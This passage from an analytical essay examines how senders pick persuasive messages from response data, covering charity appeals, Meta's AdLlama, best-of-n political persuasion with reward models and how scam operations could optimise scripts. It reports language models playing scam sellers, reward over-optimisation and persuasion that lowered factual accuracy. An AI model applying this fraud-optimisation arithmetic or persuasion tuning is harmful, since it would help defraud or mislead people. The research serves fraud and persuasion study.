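There were about 376 visits for every purchase. At Storm's rates, a spammer who needed the same 11 responses per version as the charity would have to send nearly 140 million emails per version if counting purchases, or about 370,000 if counting visits. These figures only illustrate the size of the gap, because the data are from 2008 and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. Lawful advertisers have the same difficulty. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta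 trained its ad-writing model on clicks because purchases were too sparse and noisy.

Clicks can mislead because security companies and researchers run crawlers, programs that automatically open the links in suspicious emails. Kanich and colleagues gave each pharmacy link a unique identifier, and crawlers accounted for 55.3% of the identifiers that reached the site. Counting every click would therefore more than double the apparent response. Almost 30% of the crawlers' visits came within 20 seconds of the email being sent, so the earliest clicks were especially unreliable. No crawler completed a purchase. If security software opened links in some versions of a message more often than others, the most suspicious-looking version might seem the most popular.

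### When clicks can stand in for payments

Suppose a charity sends two appeals to 10,000 people each. Appeal A has a teasing subject line, and appeal B states plainly what the money is for.

| | Clicks | Share of clickers who give | Gifts | Money at $50 a gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal A | 300 | 2% | 6 | $300 |
| Appeal B | 100 | 12% | 12 | $600 |

Appeal A gets three times as many clicks as appeal B but raises half as much money. The difference in clicks is far too large to be luck, while the difference in gifts, 6 for A and 12 for B, could easily be chance. Choosing the appeal with more clicks would still be a mistake in this case, because B is the better appeal, as the noisier gift count correctly indicates.

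The proxy fails here because the appeals affect giving in a way that clicks don't capture. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out the conditions for a proxy to work. The paper is about using language models' responses in place of people's, but the conditions come from the general theory of surrogate outcomes and apply to clicks too. The first, the Prentice criterion, is that once we know the proxy and the person's background characteristics, knowing which message they received doesn't help us predict the final outcome. For clicks, this means that similar people who click must be equally likely to give, regardless of which appeal they read. The example doesn't meet this condition, since 2% of one group and 12% of the other gave.

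The second condition is that the relationship between proxy and outcome is the same in the setting where the sender uses it as in the one where they learned it. Drift can violate this condition. If a charity finds that one in twenty people who click in December donate, it can't assume the same rate in July.

Checking the first condition requires final outcomes, which the sender wanted to avoid waiting for. Past campaigns can help, but Persson and colleagues conclude that, in general, nobody can verify a new treatment's effect without outcomes from people.

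The conditions are strict because they are meant to recover the size of an effect, but choosing a message requires only the right ranking, as in the ad surveys. In a test on Upworthy headlines, Persson and colleagues found that a language model's raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers. Such a proxy could still pick the most effective headline.

A sender who only wants a better message can therefore accept an imperfect proxy. The earlier formula needs one more factor:

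true gain in payments = spread × E(n) × √reliability × ρ.

Here the spread refers to the true payment rates, the reliability refers to the click test, and ρ is the correlation between the messages' true click rates and true payment rates. With 100,000 recipients and payments from 1 in 10,000, choosing by payments gave the charity a gain of at most about 14%. Choosing by clicks at a 1% rate would give a gain of 54% × ρ if payment rates also have a relative spread of 30%. Choosing by clicks would then give a larger gain whenever ρ is above about 0.26, and clicks arrive sooner than payments.

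That threshold rises with the size of the audience. With ten million recipients, choosing by payments would give 54% and choosing by clicks would give about 93% × ρ, so clicks would need a correlation of at least 0.58 to match payments. Senders with few responses of any other kind have the most to gain from a rough proxy, but they are also the least able to check whether ρ is positive.

### Why an implausible message might pay

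In some frauds ρ could be negative. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks why so many scam emails tell a story that most people recognise at once. In one online catalogue of such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country. A scammer who wanted the most replies would choose a different story.

Herley's explanation is that replies cost money. Sending the email is almost free, but each reply starts a long correspondence, and most people who reply will work out what is happening before they pay. If a conversation costs C, a successful one brings a net gain of G, and the scammer can't tell good prospects from bad, then talking to everyone who replies is profitable only if the share who will pay exceeds

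C / (G + C).

If 1% of the people who reply will pay, the scammer breaks even only when the gain from a success is at least 99 times the cost of a failed conversation. An absurd story puts off sceptical people before they cost the scammer anything. Herley thinks a more believable email would attract more replies and more victims but make less profit. If that is right, even the number of victims is a poor measure of a message's success, because it leaves out the cost of failed conversations.

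In the table's invented example, each victim pays $1,000. The $20 cost of a conversation is Herley's illustrative figure, and the 1.5 cents is the cost of an AI conversation, discussed below.

| Opening email | Replies | People who pay | Profit at $20 per conversation | Profit at 1.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 1,000 | 10 | −$10,000 | $9,985 |
| Implausible | 100 | 6 | $4,000 | $5,999 |

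At $20, the email with a tenth of the replies is the only profitable one.

Herley offers a model and a count of which stories appear in scam emails, but no data on which emails make money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* raises this objection and suggests that the familiar emails may come mostly from beginners who copy an old format and rarely succeed, while a smaller number of different emails earn more. The arithmetic of the screening argument is sound, but it may not explain why these emails look the way they do.

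### When conversation is cheap

Herley's argument depends on C being well above zero. He notes that when contacting a person costs nothing, as is nearly true of spam, an attacker has little reason to be selective. Language models may now make conversation nearly free too.

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten commercially hosted models play the seller in a scam that offers free furniture and takes a delivery fee in advance. The same model played the buyer in each case. All 1,200 conversations together cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each, including the buyer's side, which a real scammer wouldn't pay for. The buyer paid in 737 of them, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment. That success rate is no guide to how often people would pay, because Squire told every simulated buyer to want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery. The cost is more informative. (Willingness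 varied, however. One model refused every conversation, and another usually agreed to take payment only on delivery.)

At 1.5 cents per conversation, the believable email in the table becomes the better one. It is better whenever a conversation costs less than about $4.44, so the result would hold even if each exchange cost a hundred times as much as Squire's. It could also hold for longer frauds, such as romance-baiting scams, which *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes as involving weeks of texting. For a gain of $70, the full delivery fee in Squire's scenario, the share of respondents who must pay before the scam breaks even falls from 22% at $20 per conversation to about 0.02% at 1.5 cents.

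Cheaper conversations also make it cheaper to learn who will pay. Herley describes a catch-22 in which a scammer needs many victims to learn who is likely to pay, but can't find many victims without already knowing that. If one prospect in a thousand pays, there is a 37% chance that the first thousand conversations produce nothing. Those conversations would cost $20,000 at $20 each, which could end the operation, but only $15 at 1.5 cents each. At the lower price, a scammer can afford to follow every reply to its conclusion and score messages by payments instead of replies, although the payments arrive no sooner and are no more common.

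Screening is still useful because someone must collect the money, which often means recruiting people to move it, and any suspicious recipient might report the account. Fake victims are also getting cheaper to run. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes Chatterbox, a system that uses a language model to play victims and keep scammers talking for days or weeks. It is meant to collect transcripts, but each reply also looks to the scammer like a sign that the message worked. An absurd story that screens out sceptical people won't screen out this software, because it is built to reply.

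Herley calculated that fake prospects could do disproportionate harm to a scammer. In one of his examples, cutting the share of good prospects from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 reduces the share of the population successfully attacked by a factor of 45. That example assumes a gain of only 20 times the cost of a conversation, so the effect would be much weaker at Squire's prices. The more lasting problem for the scammer may be that replies are a less reliable proxy for good prospects when many come from machines. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models an arms race in which scammers automate telling these machines from real victims. Screening would then happen during the conversation instead of in the opening email.

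### Many messages before one decision

So far we have assigned each response to one message, as Joulani and colleagues do when they require a label on every response. A unique link provides such a label for a click, but a click on the third email may be partly due to the first two. Storm's pharmacy campaign sent its 348 million emails to 214 million distinct addresses, which gave many recipients more than one chance to respond.

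The simplest rule gives all the credit to the last message before the decision. Suppose that, per 10,000 people, a story about a charity's work brings in 2 gifts by itself, a reminder by itself brings in 3, and the story followed by the reminder brings in 12. If most people give through the link in the reminder, the rule credits the reminder with nearly all 12 gifts. If the charity therefore dropped the story, it would get only 3 gifts.

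Randomly assigning people to whole sequences solves the problem, but there are many sequences to test. An appeal of three emails with ten versions of each has 1,000 possible sequences, so a list of 100,000 people allows only 100 per sequence. The charity can do better by randomising each email separately, so that each version reaches 10,000 people and each recipient provides evidence about all three emails. This works well if the best reminder is the same whichever story came before it. Otherwise, the charity has to compare whole sequences with 100 people each.

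Conversations are harder still, because what the sender writes depends on what the other person has just written. A fundraising chatbot might send a reassuring message only to people who hesitate. If the message raises the share of them who give from 5% to 10%, and 30% of people who never hesitate give, the records will show gifts in 10% of conversations with the message and 30% of those without it. The message doubles giving among the people who receive it but appears to cut it by two thirds. To measure its effect, the charity would have to withhold it from a random half of the people who hesitate. It could instead compare whole strategies for running the conversation, but then an exchange of dozens of messages yields only one outcome to learn from.

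## Can a model trained on past responses replace the wait?

A charity that has sent email for ten years has a record of how people responded to thousands of its appeals. It can train a reward model on that record and use the model to score a new draft in about a second, without sending it to anyone. The score can replace a wait of days or weeks only if it predicts how people would respond to that draft.

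### From old responses to an instant score

The charity stores each message with the response it drew and anything else that might explain the response, such as the date and the mailing list. It then trains a reward model to predict the response from the text. The charity can generate many drafts and keep the one the reward model scores highest, which is best-of-n with the reward model as the verifier. It can also use the scores to train the model that writes the drafts, so that it produces high-scoring drafts more often.

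The earlier formula for the gain from testing needs only one change. Let c be the correlation between the reward model's scores and the messages' true effects. If both follow bell curves,

true gain = spread × E(n) × c.

Scoring another draft uses no recipients, whereas adding another version to a live test does. If c holds steady, the sender can therefore score as many drafts as the writing model can produce.

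Researchers often report the share of message pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. Under the same assumptions, a model with correlation c correctly ranks a share ½ + arcsin(c)/π of random pairs, with arcsin in radians. Ranking 57% of pairs correctly corresponds to a c of about 0.22, and 67% to about 0.5. The table applies both correlations to the charity with 100,000 recipients, a 1% response rate and a relative spread of 30%.

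| Method | Gain if the reward model orders 57% of pairs correctly | Gain if it orders 67% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, choosing from 1,000 drafts | 21% | 49% |
| Live test alone, with 50 drafts | 54% | 54% |
| Reward model cuts 1,000 drafts to 50, then a live test | 65% | 74% |

The live test beats either reward model here, and combining it with a reward model is better still. A reward model has the advantage when outcomes are rare. At one payment per 10,000 recipients, the best equal division of the list gave a gain of only about 14%, so even the weaker reward model would do better if it predicted payments. If it predicted clicks instead, the correlation between click rates and payment rates would have to be above about two thirds for it to do better.

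### Choosing replies in political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest measured case of best-of-n persuasion. About 77,000 UK adults took part in three experiments, which used 19 language models and 707 political issues. In most conditions, a model tried to move the participant towards an assigned position in a conversation of two to ten turns, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

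The researchers built the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the person would change their mind. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, or 20 in the third study, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest. Other participants talked to the same persuading model without this selection.

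Selection added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that came with their developers' own training, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, the weighted average gain was only 0.63 points. It was −0.08 in the second study, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.80 in the third.

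Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developer-trained models may give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. This would be low spread, and it supports the earlier suspicion that a thousand drafts from one model differ less than a thousand professional ads. It isn't proof, because the gain also depends on c, and a reward model that was worse at judging those models' replies would produce the same result.

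The design also limited how much the candidate replies could vary. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, most of which asked for a particular strategy such as storytelling or appeals to moral values, and all the candidate replies followed that prompt. The choice of prompt mattered about as much as the reward model. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible. A reward model that could choose between strategies might therefore have a larger effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues consider their result a likely lower bound on the method's effect.

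Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations helped much less. It added 0.26 points, a difference that could be chance. The winner's curse may be part of the reason. Some of those conversations probably did well because the person was easy to persuade, and copying the model's side of the conversation doesn't make the next person easier to persuade.

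### What the reward model left out

Conversation increased persuasion more than selection did. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points (52%). A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

That follow-up came from the first study, which didn't use the reward model, so these results don't show whether the extra 2.32 points would last as well as the rest. The reward model was trained on ratings that people gave straight after the conversation, so, like the ad surveys, it couldn't select replies for lasting effects.

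The score also left out factual accuracy, which fell. Among the open models, selection raised the number of checkable claims by 1.15 per conversation and cut the share that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. The drop was larger for the prompt that asked for facts and evidence. With that prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts.

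False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When told to make things up, Llama-3.1-405B made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The more likely explanation is that persuasive conversations contained many claims, and models that made more claims got more of them wrong.

The researchers then looked at what happens when every choice favours persuasion. They trained a separate statistical model to predict the effect of each combination of language model, prompt, personalisation and training method, and selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. The prediction for each conversation came from a model fitted to other conversations, so selecting the highest predictions shouldn't inflate the result much.

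These details come from a 2025 preprint. *Science* later published the study, and Hackenburg and colleagues report the same headline figures in the abstract, with gains of up to 51% from training methods and up to 27% from prompts.

### Why one value of n is not a curve

The experiments with the reward model have most of what is needed to plot a best-of-n persuasion curve. A model wrote several candidates, a verifier chose one, and the researchers then measured its effect on new people, so the winner's score couldn't inflate the result. But for the open models, the experiments provide only two points on the curve, n = 1 and n = 12.

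If the bell-curve formula held, a gain of 2.32 points at n = 12 would imply gains of about 0.8 points at n = 2, 3.6 at n = 100 and 4.6 at n = 1,000. But a curve that levelled off at 12, or one that peaked at 30 and then fell, would fit the same two data points. The formula also applies only loosely, because it describes a single choice, while the system chose a reply at every turn and each choice changed what the person said next.

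The third study, which used 20 candidates, can't be used to show how the gain changes with the number of candidates. It left out the open models, and only two of its four models had also been in the second study, so comparing the two studies' averages doesn't isolate the effect of adding candidates. In any case, going from 12 candidates to 20 should raise the gain by only about 15%, which can't explain a change from nothing to 0.80 points.

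A direct test would keep the model, the prompt and the reward model fixed and randomly assign participants to conversations with different numbers of candidates per turn, for example 1, 4, 16 and 64. It would need many participants because, under the formula, going from 16 to 64 candidates would add less than a point even for the open models.

### Training an ad writer on clicks

Meta used stored responses to train the model that writes ad text, rather than to choose among the model's drafts. Its advertising tools let a business enter several versions of an ad's text, and for years advertisers had used this feature to test versions they wrote themselves. Jiang and colleagues turned those tests into about 7 million pairs of ads that had the same image, title and target audience but different text. Every ad had at least 2,000 views, and the one with the higher click rate in each pair counted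 as better.

Keeping everything but the text the same is important because a restaurant and an estate agent get very different click rates however well they write. The researchers also tried training a reward model to predict the click rate of each ad by itself, but it was worse at ordering similar texts. With pairs, the reward model gives each text a score r and assumes that the probability of text 1 beating text 2 is

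1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as likely as possible. On new pairs, the reward model picked the recorded winner about 57% of the time. This somewhat understates its accuracy, because the recorded winner wasn't always the better ad. At a 3% click rate, 2,000 views produce only 60 clicks, enough to estimate the rate to within about 13%.

The researchers then trained AdLlama, a small language model based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, to write text that the reward model scored highly. In a ten-week test from February to April 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had learned to imitate a curated set of ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.0296), at about 3.3% compared with about 3.1%.

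The p-value is not especially low, and the standard error implies a 95% interval for the improvement from just under 1% to about 13%. A simpler calculation, dividing total clicks by total views, gave 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama, so the evidence for some improvement is stronger than the evidence for its size. Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they measured clicks, not sales.

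A verifier barely better than a coin flip can improve ads on a mature platform, partly because training averages its weak signal over a very large number of examples, as in Hou's comparison of noisy graders. If the reward model prefers clear offers slightly more often than chance, the writer can still learn to make clear offers.

Some of the 6.7% could also come from choosing among more versions rather than from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama made 18.5% more text variations but no more ads, so each ad had more versions on average, and Meta's delivery system shows the versions that perform best. The experiment measured the effect of giving advertisers a tool, which includes both the writing and the selection.

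### Pushing the score too far

Best-of-n can pick messages that score well for bad reasons, as it did with maths answers. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. This form of the winner's curse can be worse than the noise in a live test because the errors are consistent. If a reward model wrongly gives long messages higher scores, it will do so every time.

The bell-curve formula assumes that errors are no more common among the highest scores than a normal distribution implies, so it can't show the problem. Suppose instead that one draft in 200 exploits a blind spot in the reward model, which scores it above any other draft although its real effect is only average. In the table, c is 0.5 for the other drafts, and the gains are in units of the spread.

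| Drafts scored | Gain with no such drafts | Chance that the set contains one | Gain with such drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.81 | 6% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 39% | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 99% | 0.01 |

The blind spot hardly matters with 12 drafts, and an experiment would need a huge number of people to detect it, but with 1,000 drafts it removes nearly all the gain. A good result with 12 drafts is therefore weak evidence of how well a much larger search would do. Testing the winning draft on real people would expose the mistake, since they wouldn't share the reward model's blind spot, but that means waiting for responses again.

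The same thing can happen when a sender trains the writer, as it did at Meta. Training reliably raised the reward model's score, but Jiang and colleagues found that after some number of steps the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. The writer also tended to produce longer and longer text. Jiang and colleagues subtracted one penalty for length and another for moving too far from the original model. To decide when to stop training, they used a second reward model trained on different data and had people compare a small number of ads. The second reward model helps only where it doesn't miss the same problems as the first.

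The loss of accuracy in the political conversations is a different kind of problem. The reward model worked as intended there, because the selected replies were more persuasive, at least immediately. But its score didn't include accuracy, and a fraudster wouldn't consider less accurate replies a problem.

### Asking a model instead of training one

A sender with no past responses can ask a language model which message people would prefer, or have it simulate a panel of readers. Recent results suggest that this works much worse than training a model on past responses.

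Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on readers' clicks in Upworthy headline tests from before October 2014. They then evaluated it on 2,892 later pairs of headlines. The trained model picked the real winner 86.5% of the time, compared with 53.7% when they asked the original model which headline it would click.

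Using a much stronger model closed only part of the gap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 72.1% when only prompted, while a simple classifier using only words and word pairs got 69.4% after training on the same clicks. Jung and An also found that a trained model with 0.6 billion parameters beat every frontier model that they only prompted.

One reason is that models seem to pick what people say they like. The untrained model tended to pick headlines with questions, which got fewer clicks in the data. In one pair, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" got a click rate of 1.20%, and a version ending in "What gives?" got 0.27%. Both the small untrained model and Opus picked the version with the question.

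Prediction is harder than the 86.5% figure suggests, because Jung and An used only the most clearly separated pair of headlines from each test and left out tests without a clear difference. When their best model had to pick the top headline from all those in a test, it was right 47.0% of the time, almost the same as the 46.9% that Ye and colleagues reported in 2024 with an older model and a different split of the data. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the headline with the most clicks often won by luck.

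Training helped less with other behaviour. It improved predictions of likes on short videos by 20 points in a test on 200 videos. For news clicks, a trained model only tied with an untrained one that could see the reader's history. For how long people watched a video, nothing based on text alone did much better than chance. (Jung and An work for a company, Sigmine, but they fixed their main comparisons before running them.)

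Simulated people may also be too agreeable. Jung and An cite work in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who didn't buy. A fraudster who rehearsed on such customers would probably overestimate how well every script would work, and could choose the wrong one if some scripts provoke more resistance than others. Jung and An also cite two 2026 preprints in which simulated users picked the same winner as past A/B tests 70–80% of the time. That would be useful for screening drafts, although guessing would pick the same winner half the time.

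A sender can improve the simulation with some human data. Persson and colleagues used a sample with both a language model's answers and human clicks to learn how the two were related, then corrected the model's other answers accordingly. On the Upworthy data, the correction recovered the full effect on human readers, compared with 39% without it. The researchers also recommend averaging several answers to the same question to reduce randomness. Averaging doesn't correct a consistent bias, however, such as a preference for question headlines.

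### New messages and new audiences

The correction works only if the relationship between the model's answers and people's behaviour stays the same. Persson and colleagues conclude that this assumption is hardest to justify where simulation would be most valuable. A firm that wants to test another headline for the same readers has plenty of relevant data, but it can probably run a live test instead. Simulation would be more useful to a firm with a new kind of message or an unfamiliar audience, but that firm has less reason to trust the results.

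Reward models have the same limitation, and the studies described here mostly tested them on data similar to their training data. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited all their participants from one online platform in the UK, and they trained and used the reward model on the same issues. It did transfer between language models, since it was trained on GPT-4o's conversations and then improved Llama's. Jung and An tested on later headlines from the same site. No one has shown that a reward model trained on British political conversations would help to raise money in Brazil, and a model trained on lawful adverts might poorly predict how people respond to a message that pretends to come from a bank.

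Even advice as simple as "use facts" may not transfer between models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used the fact-based prompt for its AI persuaders because it had worked best in the earlier experiments. In other recent tests, such prompts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models substantially less persuasive.

Audiences also change, and a reward model is trained only on past responses. Jiang and colleagues point out that AdLlama learned from one fixed set of old ads. They suggest feeding the results of its own ads back into training, which could also help it discover styles that aren't in the old data. Each update would then have to wait for people to respond. The model could keep writing ads in the meantime, but the delay would make its preferences less up to date.

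Old records can also obscure what caused a response. Upworthy randomly assigned headlines to readers, and Meta's pairs differed only in their text, but ordinary mailing records have neither safeguard. If a charity always sends its emotional appeals in December, when people give more anyway, a reward model trained on its records will learn that emotional appeals work, even if the season explains the extra donations.

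### Who has the responses

Large platforms have by far the most data on past responses. Jiang and colleagues trained their ad-writing model on about 5.5 million ad texts with at least 2,000 views each, or at least 11 billion views in total. No single advertiser could collect that much, because each sees only how its own ads did. Meta sees how all advertisers' ads did and can use the results to build a tool for all of them.

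Researchers have much smaller collections, some of them public. The Upworthy archive is large enough to train a good judge of that site's headlines, and Jung and An plan to release their trained models. The political conversations required tens of thousands of paid participants, a large cost for a research group but not for a government or national campaign.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use a reward model to make a small open model highly persuasive. Their result for Llama-3.1-8B supports this, but building the reward model also took the 56,283 conversations and OpenAI's paid service, which they used to fine-tune GPT-4o. Someone without comparable responses would need to obtain the finished reward model, but could then use it without contacting any test subjects.

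Criminals have records of their own campaigns, but successes are rare. Storm's 28 purchases would be far too few to train a model to predict purchases from text. Replies and clicks are more common, but they are only proxies for success. Long conversations contain more information per victim, but as with the charity's December appeals, the records may reflect who received a message more than how well it worked.

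Scam advertisers on a large platform don't need their own collection of past responses. Meta's text tools automatically test an advertiser's versions and favour the ones that draw the most engagement, and AdLlama adds text shaped by other advertisers' results. An advertiser who got a fraudulent investment offer past Meta's review would receive the same help as a legitimate one. Ad platforms also use people's past behaviour to decide who sees an ad, so a person who clicks on one such offer could see more of them without any fraudster knowing who that person is.

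Jiang and colleagues don't report results for fraudulent ads, and their 6.7% is an average across advertisers in retail, entertainment, professional services and other sectors, so scam advertisers could gain more or less than that. A system that favours clicks could even work against a fraudster if the most clickable version attracted people who wouldn't pay. But the fraudster wouldn't have to run the test, store the responses or understand the statistics, because the platform does all of that as part of its normal service.

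## Do fraudsters select their messages by victims' responses?

Interviews with insiders and threat reports from AI companies show that fraudsters use victims' responses to decide whom to keep talking to and, to some extent, share scripts that seem to work. These sources don't describe anyone randomly assigning scripts to victims and comparing the results. An ad platform can find the version of a scam advert that gets the most clicks without the fraudster's help, but in a long fraud most of the persuading happens later, in private chats, where fraudsters would have to do the testing themselves.

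### A payment is a clear result

Fraudsters learn whether they succeeded with a particular person, which political campaigns almost never do. Ballots are secret, and many voters would have favoured the candidate anyway, but hardly anyone pays into a fake investment platform unless somebody talked them into it. A fraudster can therefore attribute nearly every payment to the fraud without a control group.

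If scam scripts had the same 30% relative spread as the charity's appeals, a reliability of one half would again take about 11 responses per script, which here means payments. A campaign ad needs 11,000 viewers for the same reliability, but fraudsters could also have to contact a huge number of people to get 11 payments.

Payments vary in size, so total takings are a noisier measure than the number of people who pay. Let k be the standard deviation of payment sizes divided by their mean, and r the relative spread of the scripts' true results. For a reliability of one half, each script then needs about

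(1 + k²) / r²

payments. With r = 0.3 and k = 3, that is 111 payments instead of 11. One victim who loses $300,000 can make an ordinary script look excellent. A fraudster can count payers instead, but then a script that brings in many small payments beats one that brings in a few enormous ones.

A victim's first payment can also be a misleading proxy for a scam's success. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends a stranger online for weeks or months and then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. According to Gressel and colleagues, the platform shows victims small gains at first and often lets them withdraw real money, and the large losses come later.

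### Who learns that a victim paid

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held more senior roles such as team leader, compound manager, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers also spoke to five victims.

Floor plans sketched by survivors and staffing data confirmed by personnel staff show how one division in Myanmar split its work. About 87% of its roughly 300 workers found new contacts and built trust with them, mostly by sending scripted text messages. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, ran the technology or managed the rest. Other divisions may split the work differently.

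The division of labour makes it hard for fraudsters to learn from payments. Once a victim trusts the worker, a senior specialist takes over the conversation, and 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-offs. One worker said they passed the account to another team when the relationship seemed stable and didn't know how that team got the money. The person who wrote the first few hundred messages may therefore never find out whether they led to a payment. Even someone who sees the whole record has the same problem as the charity in deciding which message in a sequence led to the payment.

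Some operations keep records that could connect the stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. Its social media ads led to a chatbot playing a receptionist, which sent people to Telegram with a tracking link and a promo code. Staff used ChatGPT to write daily reports on each target and to track the performance of departments such as "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team". OpenAI doesn't describe the network using these records to compare its ads or scripts, though a lawful business could easily do so.

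The network probably had enough victims to select scripts by their responses. OpenAI thinks it was defrauding hundreds of people a month, although that estimate relies on the scammers' own messages, which OpenAI couldn't verify. If 300 people paid each month and the scripts' results had a relative spread of 30%, then by the earlier formula the network could divide a month of payments among 20 scripts and pick one about 42% better than average. The true spread for scam scripts could be much smaller, which would make the gain much smaller too.

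### Choosing people

The best-documented use of responses in fraud is choosing victims. One trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that staff had to learn a new contact's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. These conversations screened victims, as the absurd opening email does in Herley's account. The daily reports in the Indonesian case had the same purpose, since they estimated how much the scammers could take from each target in the end.

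Choosing whom to target doesn't improve a message, but it can bias later comparisons between messages, as with the charity's December appeals. A script that workers use only with people who have mentioned savings will look more effective than it is.

Fraudsters also choose among types of scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran investment, romance, gambling and police impersonation schemes at the same time. OpenAI writes that such groups use whatever stories and tactics they think will work best. Running several schemes at once gives a group some evidence of what works, but the schemes differ in their targets, staff and payment methods as well as their messages.

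### Copying a successful colleague

Fraudsters can select messages without running an experiment. Gressel and colleagues found that team leaders and managers refine the scripts, and that some hand out collections of language-model prompts they consider successful. In the 34 interviews that covered AI in detail, fewer than 35% of insiders described pilot schemes of this sort. If workers copy a successful colleague, good scripts will tend to spread, even though nobody has measured the scripts' effect separately from the colleague's.

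Suppose a team has 12 workers, the size one insider gave, and each uses a different script. The scripts' true results have a relative spread of 30%, and differences in the workers' skill and in the victims they happen to get add another 50%. The manager can make everyone copy the worker with the most payments, or run a proper test by randomly assigning scripts to conversations across the whole team. The table shows how much better than average the chosen script would be with each method, using the same bell-curve formula as before.

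| Payments per script | Copy the top worker's script | Assign scripts at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 34% |
| 100 | 25% | 46% |
| Unlimited | 25% | 49% |

Copying the best worker's script gets about two thirds of the available gain when payments are scarce, so informal selection could be quite effective. But copying soon stops improving as payments accumulate, because they help the manager identify the most successful worker but not how much of that success comes from the script. A worker whose victims are reliably richer will keep ranking first whatever they write.

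(These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the best workers also write the best scripts, copying does better than the table suggests.)

Defenders who learn from their own records have the same difficulty. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, studied a system in which a language model poses as a victim and emails known scammers. Opening messages that got a reply averaged 226 characters, compared with 551 for those that didn't, and the paper recommends short openings. But messages of 301 to 500 characters had the highest reply rate. About half of the scammers' addresses that never replied were already inactive, so no wording could have worked on them. Only randomly assigning message length would show whether it matters.

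Informal selection can still add up over many years. The playbooks that insiders describe may have spread because they made money. If so, a new script from a language model would have to compete with scripts that have already survived some selection. But the playbooks may also have spread because they were easy to teach to untrained workers, and the interviews don't distinguish between these explanations.

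Most of the interviewees were low-level workers, who might not know about a test that management ran. AI companies see only what people type into their models, so they would miss a test that someone tracked in a spreadsheet. The lack of reports of controlled tests from either group is therefore weak evidence that none take place. A security vendor's claim that scammers A/B test their scripts would be worth following up, but would need details of what the scammers compared. Message logs from a raided compound, matched to its payment records, would be much better evidence.

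### What the language models are doing

All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Their routine uses were translating messages, improving their tone and drafting replies from the chat history.

OpenAI's investigators describe much the same work but see less change in it. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) found that most of the scammers it banned were fitting AI into existing playbooks, with translation among the typical tasks. In Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*, Jack Stubbs, who leads OpenAI's scam investigations, calls translation the most common misuse and describes AI as "an evolution rather than a revolution" for scammers. The scams may change only modestly even if everyone uses AI daily, because a worker who translates every message with ChatGPT may still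 be following an old script.

Researchers who talk to scammers are less able to see AI use. *Victim as a Service* noted one apparent case in the message text during its Chatterbox deployment, in which a language model played the victims. A scammer sent the fake victim a request to improve a sentence, presumably meant for a chatbot. This count includes only cases where a scammer slipped up, since well-translated messages leave no such trace.

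Fraudsters can also buy specialised tools. Anthropic (2025) describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered several companies' AI models and was marketed by its operators for romance scams. The operators of such a service could in principle learn from many customers' conversations which replies keep victims talking, much as Meta learns from many advertisers. Anthropic reports that the bot generated replies and images, but does not report that it learned from results.

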